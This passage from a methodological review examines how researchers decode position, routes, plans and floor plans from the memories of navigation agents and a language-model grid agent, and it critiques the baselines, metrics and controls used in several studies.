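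| Study | Fitted on | Tested on | What a good score can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons-Edler and colleagues | First 75% of each episode | Last 25% of the same episodes | The hidden state encodes the fact in the same way later in an episode |
| Wijmans and colleagues | Episodes in the training houses | Episodes in new houses | The decoder does not depend on a particular house |
| Conrad and colleagues | 250 seeds | 250 other seeds | The decoder works for new flights and traffic in the same airspace |

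All three are safer than picking test steps at random, which would put almost identical neighbouring steps in both the training and test data. Splitting by time still leaves the same arena in both. If one unit became active near a certain lake, a decoder could link that unit to the lake's coordinates and score well even if the hidden state held no general code for position. Simmons-Edler and colleagues guarded against this by fitting each decoder on many arenas at once and varying the number of arenas. But a bad score on their split is hard to interpret, because the foraging agents explore at first and later return to places they know. The last quarter of an episode therefore differs from the rest in behaviour as well as in time.

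A test error also needs a baseline. Simmons-Edler and colleagues compared their decoders with the average displacement over the same number of steps. Wijmans and colleagues trained a second set of decoders on hidden states taken from the wrong trajectory. Neither baseline includes any information about the agent's current situation, so a decoder can beat them using only the agent's present position or direction of travel. None of these studies reports the stricter baseline of an equally flexible decoder that receives only the current observation.

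### Position in the foraging arena

Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a separate linear decoder for each time offset $\Delta t$. Each decoder used the 512 GRU units to predict the two-dimensional displacement between the agent's current position and its position $\Delta t$ steps earlier or later. The decoders beat the baseline for offsets of up to 50 to 100 steps in both directions, and they improved over training. This held only in coordinates fixed to the arena. Late in training, decoding was no better than chance in coordinates centred on the agent and aligned with its orientation.

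Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest that a preference for arena-fixed coordinates may explain why the agents often return to their starting point. But the auxiliary objective trained the agents to output their position in those coordinates. The preference may come from that objective, so comparing the two coordinate systems can't show which one an agent would adopt if trained on reward alone.

A single decoder also worked across many arenas for the same agent. Simmons-Edler and colleagues attribute this to the arenas' shared size (96 by 96 cells), orientation and central starting point. They compare the agent to an insect that keeps its bearings by polarised light. Removing 90% of the network's weights during training moderately improved decoding and left the agent's performance about the same.

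They interpret the decoding of past positions as memory and that of future positions as planning. The symmetry between the two suggests that both might instead come from the agent's current position and direction of travel, which carry information about past and future even if the agent remembers no path and plans none. An agent near the north wall has probably come from the south and will probably go back there, and an agent walking east was recently further west and will soon be further east. The decoders' weights are compatible with this explanation. Decoders for the past and the future relied on overlapping groups of units, and the overlap shrank at longer offsets, where direction of travel should matter less. A decoder given only the current position and the last few actions would show how much of the 50 to 100 steps this explains.

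### The path behind the agent

For the blind agent, Wijmans and colleagues used a more powerful decoder, a three-layer network. Good predictions therefore show that the LSTM's state contains the information, but not that the next layer could extract it with a weighted sum. A separate decoder for each offset $k$ predicted the displacement $s_{t-k} - s_t$ from the current position to the earlier one.

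At 100 steps back, the average error was 1.0 metres, compared with 3.2 metres for the decoders with mismatched hidden states. They also report the relative error, which divides each error by the true displacement:

$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\lVert \hat{s}_{t-k} - s_{t-k} \rVert}{\lVert s_{t-k} - s_t \rVert}$$

Here the average relative errors were 0.55 and 1.0. A decoder that always predicts the current position has a relative error of exactly 1, so the mismatched decoders did about as well as this baseline.

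The current observation could account for part of this advantage. At step 100, the position 100 steps earlier is the starting point, so reversing the sign of the agent's position input gives the exact answer. The reversed input is still close to the correct answer shortly after step 100 but becomes less useful later in the episode, so a low error there would be better evidence of memory. Reporting the error by time since the start would therefore help even without another baseline.

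The blind agent often wanders into a dead end and has to come back. Wijmans and colleagues call such a detour an excursion if it roughly forms a loop. They marked excursions by hand in 216 test episodes and found at least one in 62% of them. The average excursion lasted 101 steps and covered 8.23 metres. Decoders recovered positions less accurately on excursions than on the rest of the path. Another decoder, which mapped all the places the agent had visited, was also less confident along the detour in the example they show.

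Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agent forgets excursions and keeps what is relevant to reaching the goal. This makes sense for an agent with limited memory, because a dead end is of little further use once the agent knows to avoid it. Their results don't rule out two other explanations:

- Loops are harder to guess. A decoder that knows only the agent's general direction of travel will place its earlier positions roughly along a line behind it. That is nearly right for a direct path and wrong for a loop, so it would produce the same pattern even if the agent remembered no part of its path.
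- The comparison uses relative error. An agent coming out of a loop may be close to where it was many steps before, which makes the true displacement small and the relative error large. A miss of half a metre gives a relative error of 0.1 if the agent has moved 5 metres and 0.5 if it has moved only 1 metre.

Reporting absolute errors for excursions and ordinary stretches would deal with the small denominators. Applying the observation-only decoder to both would address the other problem. The results would point to selective forgetting only if using the hidden state improved predictions less on excursions than on ordinary stretches.

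### The path ahead

The same method can predict the blind agent's future positions, but only at short range. At 10 steps ahead, both the absolute and the relative error were lower than chance. At longer range, the absolute error was about the same as chance and the relative error was worse than chance. Wijmans and colleagues traced this to large errors when the agent was about to turn back. They point out that if the agent's memory showed a dead end ahead, the agent would not go there, so its memory can't contain the fact that it will turn back. On this account, the decoder recovers where the agent would end up if all went well, which is closer to an expectation than to a record of future positions.

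Janny and colleagues made a stronger claim about the Naver robot. They recorded 500,000 simulated episodes and fitted decoders to predict the robot's pose (its position and heading) at each of its next 20 decisions, about 6 seconds ahead at three decisions per second. The decoders received no observations made after the moment of prediction. The team tested them on 39,000 trajectories in buildings not used in training.

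| Decoder | Position error (m) | Heading error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, from the hidden state | 0.767 | 0.386 |
| The agent's own GRU, run forward without new observations | 0.564 | 0.342 |
| Linear, with the goal and "previous action" added | 0.441 | 0.205 |

At its top simulated speed of 1 metre per second, the robot could travel more than 6 metres in this time, so an error of 0.767 metres looks small. Janny and colleagues argue that the decoder can't be this accurate unless the hidden state contains a model of how the robot moves and a latent plan, because future poses depend on future actions. They also point to examples in which the predicted path turns where the real one does.

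The 0.441 figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The "previous action" is the one just before the predicted pose, not the one before the moment of prediction. To predict the pose after 20 decisions, the decoder receives the current hidden state and the command from the 20th decision. That command sets a forward speed and a turning speed, so it indicates whether the robot will still be driving and which way it will be turning. Part of the improvement from 0.767 to 0.441 may therefore come from information about the future that isn't in the hidden state. The row for the agent's own GRU avoids this problem, but Janny and colleagues added a three-layer network, trained to make the predictions, to replace the missing observations. Some of the accuracy may come from that network.

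The linear decoder could have reached 0.767 metres even if the hidden state contains no plan. Future poses depend on future actions, but those actions may be predictable from other information. A robot driving down a corridor at full speed with its goal straight ahead will most likely keep driving, and it will slow down near its goal. Someone who had watched the robot for a while could predict this from its pose, speed and goal, all of which the hidden state contains or reflects. The robot's policy is also a linear function of the hidden state, so the probabilities of its next action are available to a linear decoder by design.

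Deciding between these interpretations would need a baseline decoder that receives the robot's current pose, speed, goal and sensor readings but not the hidden state. It would need to be as flexible as the original decoder and trained on the same episodes. If its error is also about 0.77 metres, a latent plan isn't needed to explain the result. If its error is clearly larger, the hidden state contains extra information about the future, although this could still be a memory of walls that are out of view. Janny and colleagues don't report this baseline, so their result mainly shows that the robot's behaviour is predictable over a few seconds.

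They are more cautious about longer plans, and found no evidence that the agent gets these right. The robot sometimes showed what they call tunnel vision, choosing a route that a person could have seen was blocked. They did find signs of a change of plan in the network's estimate of future reward, which is another readout of the hidden state. In one demonstration, people were blocking a doorway, and the robot tried a different way round. The estimate fell below zero as this attempt failed, then jumped when the robot turned back. One would expect such a jump if the robot had adopted a new route. But the output is trained to predict reward, and a robot facing out of a dead end is likely to get more reward than one facing into it, whether or not it has a plan. The evidence also comes from only one episode, which they analysed afterwards.

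### Two routes through the same place

A plan is easiest to detect where the agent could take more than one route. In the shortcut maze, for example, an agent below the corridor can head for the gap or for the entrance further on. Liu and Borisyuk first analyzed the hidden states without labels. They reduced the 64 GRU units to two dimensions with UMAP, which is designed to keep similar states close together, and grouped the resulting points with k-means clustering. In well-trained agents, the clusters often corresponded to parts of a route. States in the corridor separated from states below it, and states on the long way round often separated from states on the shortcut.

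To measure this, they divided the steps below the corridor into two sets. The "pre-shortcut" set contains steps from episodes in which the agent went on to take the shortcut, and the "pre-entrance" set contains steps from episodes in which it went on to use the long way's entrance. They then computed a Wasserstein distance between the two sets, using all 64 units. Each state $u_i$ in the smaller set gets a different partner $v_j$ from the larger one, in whichever way makes the total distance smallest:

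$$W = \frac{1}{N D}\, \min_{\text{pairings}} \sum_{(i,j)} \lVert u_i - v_j \rVert$$

$N$ is the number of pairs, and $D$ is the largest distance between any two recorded states. If $W$ is close to 0, every state in the smaller set is nearly identical to one in the other. The two sets cover similar positions, but the score rose steadily with training and was higher in agents that used the shortcut more. Liu and Borisyuk conclude that the hidden state encodes the intended route as well as the current position.

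They acknowledge that the score could rise just because, as the agent improves, the two sets of steps differ more in what it sees. The pink wall is visible only when the gap is closed. A skilled agent takes the shortcut whenever it is open, so nearly all its pre-shortcut steps come from open episodes and its pre-entrance steps from closed ones. An unskilled agent often takes the long way even when the shortcut is open, so its pre-entrance steps come from both kinds of episode.

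Their first reply is that the score kept rising after about 2 million steps in agents trained with the shortcut open 80% of the time, although shortcut use had levelled off by then at around 90%. They also repeated the analysis with open episodes only, which removes the pink wall from both sets, and the score still increased with skill. Both replies weaken the objection, but agents can keep changing their exact paths after their success has levelled off, and even in open episodes an agent walking towards the gap has a different view from one walking past it.

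The score also depends on the relative sizes of the two sets of states. Suppose both sets come from the same distribution. With 100 states in each, every state must be matched to a different partner, and some of the matches will be poor. With 100 in one and 1,000 in the other, each of the 100 has many more possible partners and can usually be matched to a closer one, so $W$ is lower. An agent that rarely takes the shortcut has few pre-shortcut states. As it starts to use the shortcut in most open episodes, the two sets become more equal in size, which raises $W$ even if the network hasn't changed. Shuffling the route labels between episodes and recomputing the score would measure this effect.

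Prescribed trajectories remove both problems. Liu and Borisyuk copied the actions of one agent that took the shortcut about 60% of the time and replayed them to the other agents, using open episodes. All the networks then receive the same observations, and the sets are the same size at every stage of training. The separation between the networks' responses to the two kinds of path still grew with training, so changes in behaviour can't be the only cause.

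This control also makes the word "intended" harder to defend. During a replay, the agent whose hidden states are recorded does not choose the route. Its state counts as pre-entrance if the replayed actions lead to the entrance, even if the agent would have taken the shortcut. Any separation between the two sets must then come from something the replayed paths have in common, such as the direction of travel, the recent views or the ground already covered. A trained network may keep a better record of these, which would help it navigate but would be memory of a path rather than a plan.

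To test for a plan, one could replay the copied actions only part of the way and then let each agent continue by itself. One decoder would predict the agent's own choice from its hidden state at that point, and a baseline decoder would predict it from the agent's position, heading and current view. If the hidden state predicts the choice better, it contains information about the route that the baseline's inputs do not provide.

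Liu and Borisyuk also computed the score separately for landmark-sensitive units and for the rest, using open episodes from late in training. A higher score for the landmark-sensitive units would not be enough to link the landmark to the choice of route. A skilled agent takes different routes in closed and open episodes, so a unit that responds only to the route can also count as landmark-sensitive, and such a unit would separate the routes anyway. Selecting units by their response to the wall on a replayed path would avoid this problem.

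### Distances between states and distances in space

The route score depends on distances between hidden states, which a linear decoder does not use. Suppose two units hold the agent's coordinates but change by only 0.01 per metre, while a third switches between 0 and 1 depending on the goal. A linear decoder with a small penalty recovers position perfectly by giving the two units weights of 100. But two states recorded at the same spot with different goals are 1 apart, while two states recorded 10 metres apart with the same goal differ by 0.1, so distances between states are almost unrelated to distances in space.

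A researcher can test whether similar hidden states correspond to nearby places by correlating the distance between each pair of recorded states with the walking distance between the agent's positions at those moments.

### When a decoder stops working

If a decoder fails, the information may be missing, or the network may store it in a form the decoder can't read. The drone study addresses this problem. The drone flies at 1.5 metres per second through an area 20 metres square with ten other aircraft, and its policy reads from an LSTM with 64 units. The drone receives its distances to the area's edges at every step, but its information about the other aircraft is often out of date or missing. Sometimes a supervisor, such as a pilot or a safety system, overrides the drone's actions for one or two seconds, and the LSTM keeps updating during that time.

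Conrad and colleagues first fitted ridge decoders to uninterrupted flights. They standardised each target to a variance of 1 and scored the decoder by

$$\mathcal{D} = 1 - \text{RMSE}^2$$

where RMSE is the root-mean-square error. Always guessing the average gives 0 and perfect decoding gives 1. The next action scored 0.91, as one would expect, since the policy computes it from the same hidden state. The drone's current position scored 0.80 to 0.86, and the distance to the nearest aircraft 0.72. For the same two quantities 10 steps earlier (one second), the scores were 0.72 to 0.84, and 30 steps earlier they were 0.55 to 0.64. Conrad and colleagues describe this decline as a gradually fading memory trace.

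A rough calculation suggests that, for position, no memory trace is needed. If the drone's positions are spread evenly over the area, each coordinate has a variance of $20^2/12 \approx 33$. In three seconds of straight flight it covers 4.5 metres, so the mean squared change in each coordinate is about 10. The correlation between the current coordinate and the one three seconds ago is then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{10}{2 \times 33} \approx 0.85$$

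A decoder that knew the current position exactly would score $\rho^2 \approx 0.72$ on the past position. Since the current position can be decoded at only 0.80 to 0.86, the expected score drops to about 0.6, in the middle of the reported range. The same calculation for one second gives about 0.8, which also fits. These scores therefore don't show that the drone remembers its path, though it may well do so.

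The interruptions provide a more informative comparison. For each seed, Conrad and colleagues ran one flight without an interruption and one with it, and compared the hidden states 15 to 60 steps after the handback. Let $\mathcal{D}_{A \to B}$ be the score of a decoder fitted on flights of type $A$ and tested on type $B$, with $R$ for uninterrupted and $I$ for interrupted flights. The drop in the original decoder's score has two parts:

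$$\mathcal{D}_{R\to R} - \mathcal{D}_{R\to I} = \underbrace{(\mathcal{D}_{R\to R} - \mathcal{D}_{I\to I})}_{\text{less can be decoded}} + \underbrace{(\mathcal{D}_{I\to I} - \mathcal{D}_{R\to I})}_{\text{stored differently}}$$

If an interruption only moved a variable from one unit to another, the original decoder would fail completely, but a decoder refitted on interrupted flights would do as well as before. The whole drop would be in the second part. Conrad and colleagues call the first part the within-arm gap, but in their results they instead discuss a "corrected gap", which keeps the original decoder and subtracts an estimate of the mismatch.

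The corrected gaps were mostly positive, largest for past variables and the policy's own output, and generally smaller for current variables. Conrad and colleagues explain that new observations soon restore information about the present, whereas information about the past has to come from memory. For the first steps of the comparison, though, "30 steps ago" falls during or just before the interruption, when the supervisor was making turns that the drone might not have made. If the decoder infers the past from the present, it will do worse after an unusual manoeuvre, even if the LSTM has lost no information.

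Conrad and colleagues found that larger gaps went with worse flights. In the quarter of episodes with the smallest gaps, 39% of interrupted flights failed when their uninterrupted twins had succeeded, compared with 54% in the quarter with the largest gaps. The association remained after they controlled for how far the interruption had displaced the drone, its heading error and its distance from the nearest aircraft. They also copied the LSTM's state from interrupted flights into the matching uninterrupted ones, without moving the drone, and collisions rose by 4.6%. The altered state is therefore harmful in itself, but not necessarily because it has lost information. A state that still contained all the information, but in a form the policy couldn't use, would do the same damage.

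Clearing the LSTM at handback increased collisions further, so the altered state must retain something useful. Conrad and colleagues also built three versions of the network that receive the action the policy had proposed and a signal that a supervisor had replaced it. In these versions, more remained decodable after an interruption, and the collision rate after handback fell from 0.15 to between 0.04 and 0.06. They caution that lower decodability need not mean the information is permanently lost, because their decoders are linear, and they recommend trying nonlinear ones next.

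## Decoding floor plans, and passing one agent's memory to another

The decoders discussed so far predicted a few numbers at a time, such as the coordinates of a past position. A floor plan is a much larger target because the decoder has to predict whether an agent could stand in each of thousands of places, including places the agent never reached. Wijmans and colleagues looked for a floor plan in the blind agent's memory by training a network to draw one from it, and by giving the memory to a second agent to see whether that agent took a better route.

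### Drawing the map

The drawing network receives all 3,072 numbers of the LSTM's state. Two fully connected layers turn them into 4,608 numbers, arranged as a 6 by 6 grid with 128 values per cell. Convolutional layers, which compute each cell from its neighbours, then double the grid's width and height four times, to 96 by 96. The output is an occupancy map that gives the probability that each cell is free.

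Wijmans and colleagues trained this decoder on 30 evenly spaced moments from each episode in the training houses. They tested it on the final memories from 5,000 episodes in houses new to both the agent and the decoder. The decoder made predictions only for places within 2.5 metres of the agent's path.

They scored each map by its overlap with the true one, also called intersection over union. If $P$ is the set of cells that the decoder calls free and $F$ is the set that really are free, then

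$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|P \cap F|}{|P \cup F|}$$

The average overlap was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for a control LSTM that had random weights and received the same inputs along the same paths.

These numbers are hard to judge without knowing how well a decoder would score by giving the same answer for every cell. If it called every cell free, its overlap would equal the share of free cells. Wijmans and colleagues don't report that share or specify whether they counted free cells, blocked cells or both. But free and blocked cells probably each make up well over 12.5% of the area near a path through a house, so the untrained control seems to do worse than a constant answer would. Part of the 20-point gap may therefore come from how readily each decoder calls a cell free.

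### What the decoder already knows about houses

In one example, the agent follows a wall and the decoder draws a second wall parallel to it, as if the agent were in a corridor. The blind agent can't have sensed a wall it never touched, so its memory of this particular house can contain only its path and collisions. The rest of the drawing is a guess based on what houses are usually like.

The decoder can make such guesses by itself, because it was trained on hundreds of houses. *Occupancy Anticipation for Efficient Exploration and Navigation* (2020) describes a network designed to do this, which uses a robot's colour and depth images to infer which areas are free beyond what the robot can see. Wijmans and colleagues accept that predicting unvisited places requires general knowledge of houses, and they call the agent's memory necessary but not sufficient.

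The untrained control limits how much this knowledge can explain, because its decoder had the same design and training houses, and so the same chance to learn about corridors. But general knowledge is most useful when combined with a good record of the path. A decoder that recovered only the agent's past positions could mark a band of free space along them and add walls beside any long straight stretch. The resulting map might look convincing even if the memory held no information about walls.

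Two more decoders would help separate these possibilities. One would receive the agent's true path instead of its memory, and the other the path and a list of collisions. If the path alone gave an overlap of about 32.5%, a memory of past positions would be enough to explain the result. The second decoder would show roughly how good a map one could draw from everything the agent had sensed, and so how much of that information the LSTM had lost.

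### The sighted agent and two measures that disagree

Wijmans and colleagues repeated the analysis on an agent with a depth camera, which they trained and tested in a different set of houses. The result depends on the measure:

| Memory of the sighted agent | Overlap | Class-balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 40.1% | 61.8% |
| Untrained control | 42.9% | 53.1% |

Class-balanced accuracy is the average of the decoder's accuracy on free cells and its accuracy on blocked cells. A decoder that gives the same answer for every cell scores 50%, because it gets every cell of one type right and every cell of the other type wrong.

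A decoder that can't tell free cells from blocked ones can still have a higher overlap than one that can. Suppose a map has 100 cells, of which 60 are free. A decoder that calls every cell free has an overlap of 60/100, or 60%, and a balanced accuracy of 50%. A second decoder gets 36 of the free cells and 28 of the 40 blocked ones right. It calls the other 12 blocked cells free, so the union contains 60 + 12 = 72 cells and the overlap is 36/72, or 50%. Its balanced accuracy is higher, at 65%, which is the average of 36/60 and 28/40.

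Something similar may have happened with the sighted agent. The untrained control's balanced accuracy is only 3 points better than a constant answer, so its overlap of 42.9% may come mostly from calling many cells free. If so, the trained memory contains more information about the layout than the control's does. That information could still be about the agent's surroundings at the end of the episode, since the depth camera shows them directly. The area under the ROC curve would be a useful third measure because it doesn't depend on the probability threshold for calling a cell free.

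Given this mixed result, Wijmans and colleagues conjecture that agents build maps only if a task has no easier solution. For example, an agent that can see a doorway can steer towards it and needs to remember little more than which doorways it has tried. One could test the conjecture by training agents in the same houses with different camera ranges, from a few centimetres to several metres. If the conjecture is right, maps of places that are out of view should become harder to decode as the range increases.

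The blind agent's 32.5% and the sighted agent's 40.1% are not comparable, because they come from different houses, which may have different shares of free space. A better comparison would use the same houses and report balanced accuracy for the blind agent too.

### Giving the memory to a probe agent

The second method has a precedent in animal research. In 1973 Emil Menzel reported an experiment in which a person carried a chimpanzee around and showed it where food was hidden. Once free, the chimpanzee took shortcuts from one piece of food to the next instead of retracing the person's route.

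In Wijmans and colleagues' version, the first agent travels from a start S to a target T. A probe agent with the same design, sensors and reward then makes the same journey. The probe agent uses the same coordinates, and its LSTM starts with the first agent's final state instead of zeros. Wijmans and colleagues trained the probe agent by reinforcement learning but left the first agent unchanged. The test houses were new to both agents.

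The probe agent reached an SPL of 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agent. This 22-point difference overstates the value of the memory, because the two agents were tested differently. The probe agent's test leaves out the 5% of episodes in which the first agent failed. Without them, the first agent's SPL would be 62.9/0.951, or about 66%. The probe agent also starts with the heading that the first agent had at the target.

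It is fairer to compare the main probe agent with other probe agents. Wijmans and colleagues trained one group that started with an empty memory and another that started with the memory of an untrained network they had moved along the first agent's path. Both groups took the same test as the main probe agent, which started with the trained memory and scored 13 points higher on SPL and 4 points higher on success than either group. The untrained memory was no better than an empty one, even though random networks retain some information about their inputs.

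By subtraction, the two control groups must have had an SPL of about 72%. That is still 6 points above the first agent's corrected score, so something other than memory, perhaps the starting heading, also made the second journey easier.

Wijmans and colleagues also note that the best sighted agents reach about 84%, and they describe a blind agent's memory as being as valuable as vision. The sighted agents, however, achieve this on their first visit to a house, while the probe agent benefits from a journey another agent has already completed. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but it doesn't show that memory can replace a camera in an unfamiliar house.

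### A map or a good route

The first agent's memory could produce a gain of 13 points without containing a map. A record of the route it took would help any agent going to the same target, and even a single fact, such as which way to go round a large obstacle, could shorten the path by many metres. Wijmans and colleagues therefore looked for three signs that the memory contains more than the first agent's route.

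The first sign is that probe agents given the memory did as well going from T back to S as going from S to T, within the margin of error. The memory therefore can't be only a sequence of turns to replay, but it could still be a list of places along the way, which an agent can follow in either direction.

They also checked whether the probe agent skips the first agent's detours. For two paths $A$ and $B$, let $D(A,B)$ be the average walking distance from a point on $A$ to the nearest point on $B$. The score for removing detours is

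$$D(\text{first agent},\ \text{probe agent}) - D(\text{probe agent},\ \text{first agent})$$

Suppose the first agent walks 10 metres in a straight line but also goes 4 metres into a side room and back. The probe agent walks only the straight line. The detour makes up 8 of the first agent's 18 metres, and its points are on average 2 metres from the line, so the first term is 8/18 × 2, or about 0.89 metres. The second term is zero because every point on the probe agent's path is also on the first agent's.

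The probe agent with the trained memory avoided more detours than the control groups. It scored 0.52 metres on the way out and 0.51 on the way back, while the control groups scored between 0.21 and 0.25. They scored above zero because even an agent without useful memory won't repeat every wrong turn that another agent made.

Wijmans and colleagues explain this partly by their finding that the blind agent forgets its detours. But forgetting a dead end doesn't help an agent avoid it. The first agent entered the dead end because it didn't know what was there, and a probe agent without that knowledge might do the same. To avoid it, the probe agent needs to remember either that the way is blocked or which way worked. If the memory has lost the detours, it more likely contains which way worked, and is closer to a route with the detours removed than to a full plan of the house.

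The third sign, travel through places the first agent never visited, would be the best evidence for a map. In episodes where the first agent's SPL was below average, the probe agent's path was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the first agent's path. On the return journey, the distance was 0.55 metres. Wijmans and colleagues argue that both distances would be zero if the probe agent only followed the first agent's path. They conclude that the memory contains inferences about unvisited space, for example that an agent can cut diagonally across a room whose edges it has followed.

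However, zero is too low a baseline. The average of 0.32 metres is little more than one forward step of 0.25 metres, and two agents walking down the same corridor could easily be that far apart. A probe agent with an empty memory would also leave the first agent's path, but the paper gives no distance for the control groups. The average may combine some long shortcuts with many small deviations.

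Cutting across a room also doesn't require inference about that room. The agent always has the direction of its goal, so it could head that way without any information about what is in between. A stronger test would compare rooms that differ only in whether something blocks the diagonal, where the first agent's path and collisions could reveal the difference. If the memory contains the inference, the probe agent should attempt the diagonal more often when it is free.

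Another way to test whether the memory holds a map or only a route would be to change the destination. Both of the journeys that Wijmans and colleagues tested connect S and T, so a remembered route is ideal for them. One could instead send the probe agent to a third place, such as a room that the first agent passed without entering or a dead end that it explored. A remembered route from S to T would help only where the new journey overlaps it, while a map should help with the rest as well.

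### Who can read the memory

In a further experiment, Wijmans and colleagues removed the probe agent's position and heading inputs, so it had to track its movements from its previous actions. They also changed the reward to make learning easier, for instance by rewarding turns towards the shortest path. The probe agent still often succeeded on journeys of up to about 5 metres. The return journey was easier, because the agent starts facing away from its goal and can make progress by turning round and walking forward. The memory is therefore enough for short trips without a position sensor, though a short trip in a nearly straight line needs only a distance and a direction.

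These results are about what the first agent's memory contains. They don't show how that agent uses it, because Wijmans and colleagues trained the probe agent specifically to use that memory. In effect, the probe agent is a very powerful decoder that learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. It may have learned to extract information that doesn't influence the first agent's actions. The first agent was never rewarded for making a journey twice, and its episode was over by the time the researchers copied its memory.

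A simple addition would be to put the first agent back at S with its final memory and no further training. If it took a shorter route than it does with an empty memory, that would show that its own policy can use what it has stored. If the route were no shorter, the result would be ambiguous, because the agent never jumps from the target back to the start in training.

### Local maps from a robot in a real building

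More recent work has decoded maps from an agent that can see. Janny and colleagues trained a network to predict an occupancy map of the 3 by 3 metres around the Naver robot from its GRU state. They trained the network in simulated houses and tested it in their own building, first in simulation and then with GRU states recorded on the real robot in 14 episodes. When they combined the local maps from many moments and laid them over the building's floor plan, the two matched very well, even around doors and transparent walls, which are difficult for range sensors.

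The two decoders had different tasks, which may explain why this result differs from the mixed one for the agent with a depth camera. Wijmans and colleagues tried to decode everything within 2.5 metres of the agent's whole path, at the end of the episode and in coordinates fixed to the start. The robot's decoder has to recover only the immediate surroundings, much of which are in view of the sensors at that moment. Janny and colleagues assembled the large map of the building outside the network, using the robot's estimates of its own position to place each piece, so it isn't evidence of a large map in memory.

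The errors also suggest that the local maps depend heavily on current sensor readings. The errors were large in the sensors' dead zone, an area close to the robot that the sensors don't cover. When the robot drives past a table, the table is in this zone for only a second or two, so if the robot's memory reliably retained such details, the decoder should do better there.

Janny and colleagues don't report an untrained control for this analysis, which would be especially useful because even an untrained network may pass on enough of the current range readings for a decoder to draw the nearest walls. Scoring only the cells that the sensors covered earlier in the episode but don't cover now would test memory more directly. Even without these checks, the experiment shows that a decoder fitted entirely in simulation can work on a physical robot's memory, which the studies of simulated agents couldn't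 show.

### A language model that sees the whole grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) later applied the same idea to an agent built from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. At every step, the model receives the entire grid as text, ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, writes out its reasoning, and chooses one move towards the goal. The researchers had also tried hiding part of the grid, but the model then moved into walls and towards known dead ends.

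They recorded the model's activations, the vectors it passes from layer to layer, just before and just after its reasoning. A probe took one of these vectors and a cell's coordinates, and predicted whether the cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. A small neural network probe with one hidden layer of 1,024 units classified about 70% of cells correctly, and 75.7% on 11 by 11 grids. A linear probe classified only 39.1% correctly on the same 11 by 11 grids.

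Arghal and colleagues infer that the model encodes the grid non-linearly. Their linear probe couldn't have succeeded in any case, though. For an activation vector $v$ and a cell at $(x, y)$, its score for each type of cell $c$ has the form

$$\text{score}_c = w_c \cdot v + a_c x + b_c y + k_c$$

The activation adds the same amount to a type's score at every cell in the grid, so it can make walls more likely overall but not at one cell relative to another. The boundary between "wall" and "open" is therefore a straight line with the same slope for every grid. Fitting a separate linear probe for each cell would fairly test whether the encoding is linear.

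The more flexible probe usually found the correct cells for the agent and the goal, but it also marked several neighbouring cells. Some of this blurring probably comes from how the probe was fitted. Arghal and colleagues repeated the rare types of cell until every type was equally common, which encourages a probe to predict "agent" and "goal" too often. Choosing only the most probable cell avoids this problem. That cell was less often exactly right on larger grids, but even on the largest ones it was on average less than two steps from the true position. The probe was worse at recovering walls. The accuracy of the whole map fell from 75% to 60% after the model had finished reasoning.

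By contrast, a different decoder predicted the first move more accurately after the reasoning (66.5% of cases) than before it (41.5%). Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from encoding the layout of the grid towards encoding the choice of an action.

They also asked whether the decoded maps could explain the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid would have been right on the decoded one. But chance could account for much of this, because on an open grid two of the four moves often lead towards the goal. Over all moves, 82.5% were optimal on the decoded grid, compared with about 87% on the true grid, so the true grid predicted the model's behaviour better.

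The language model needs a stored map much less than the blind agent does, because it can look up any wall in its prompt when it chooses a move. The decoded map also doesn't meet Li and colleagues' condition that a world model must be learned, since the prompt already lists the contents of every cell. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations with activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. Replacing a single layer at the positions they had probed had no effect on the model's moves. The moves changed only when they replaced all layers at once, either where the prompt describes the grid or immediately before the model outputs its move.

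## Checking that a result is not an artefact

A clear heatmap or an accurate probe can mislead even if the analysis contains no errors. The network might have produced the same result without training, or two slowly drifting signals might have matched by chance. The probe may have memorised the answers, or the researcher's choice of settings may have produced the result. A check that catches one of these problems usually misses the others, so a convincing study needs several checks.

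### Place-like units without training

Luo and colleagues found place-like units in networks that had never learned to navigate. They took 24 pictures, one every 15 degrees, at each point of a 17 by 17 grid in a square area of a virtual laboratory. They fed these pictures one at a time to networks designed to recognise objects in photographs, so the networks had no memory and no information about movement. They tested two convolutional networks (VGG-16 and ResNet-50) and a vision transformer, each in two versions, one trained on photographs and one with random weights.

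Many units met the criteria for place, head-direction or border cells, even in the networks with random weights. Most responded to a mixture of location, head direction and borders. To count as a place field, a patch of activity had to cover at least 10 pixels of the map and at most half of the area. This test isn't hard to pass, because neighbouring locations have similar views, so even a random weighted sum of the pixels changes fairly smoothly from place to place. If the network then sets negative values to zero, as VGG-16 does, the result is often a few smooth patches of activity.

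Luo and colleagues also fitted linear decoders for location, heading and distance to the nearest wall. With 30% of the locations used for fitting, the decoders clearly beat guessing on both trained and untrained networks, though they were less accurate on the untrained VGG-16 than on the trained one. The test locations were not in the fitting data, but they were close to locations that were. If a researcher picks 30% of a grid at random, a location away from the edge has a 94% chance of having at least one of its eight neighbours in the fitting data, so the decoders mostly had to interpolate.

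The team then removed the units with the strongest place, direction or border responses and refitted the decoders on the rest. Removing even a large share of these units had little effect on decoding, no more than removing the same number at random. Removing the units with the largest decoder weights had a greater effect, but some decoding was still possible. The spatial information was therefore spread widely across the network.

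The journal eLife published the paper by Luo and colleagues in August 2024 with three reviews. Its editors called the findings important but said the direct evidence for the conclusion was incomplete. One reviewer suspected that distinctive patterns on the nearby walls made each place easy to identify. The same reviewer pointed out that spatial cells in rodents persist in the dark, where these networks would have no input. Another asked why grid cells were missing and objected that fitting the decoders gave the networks a spatial error signal.

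The third reviewer argued that the units poorly matched real spatial cells. The direction units also varied with location, as if they responded to particular visual features, and few units responded to place regardless of heading. This reviewer added that one has to show that real recordings are no better than the control, not just that a control exists.

Luo and colleagues replied that they were proposing a null hypothesis rather than a model of the brain. They defended linear decoders as standard practice and noted that decoding also worked on untrained networks. They planned to blur the images to match rodent vision and to vary the environment.

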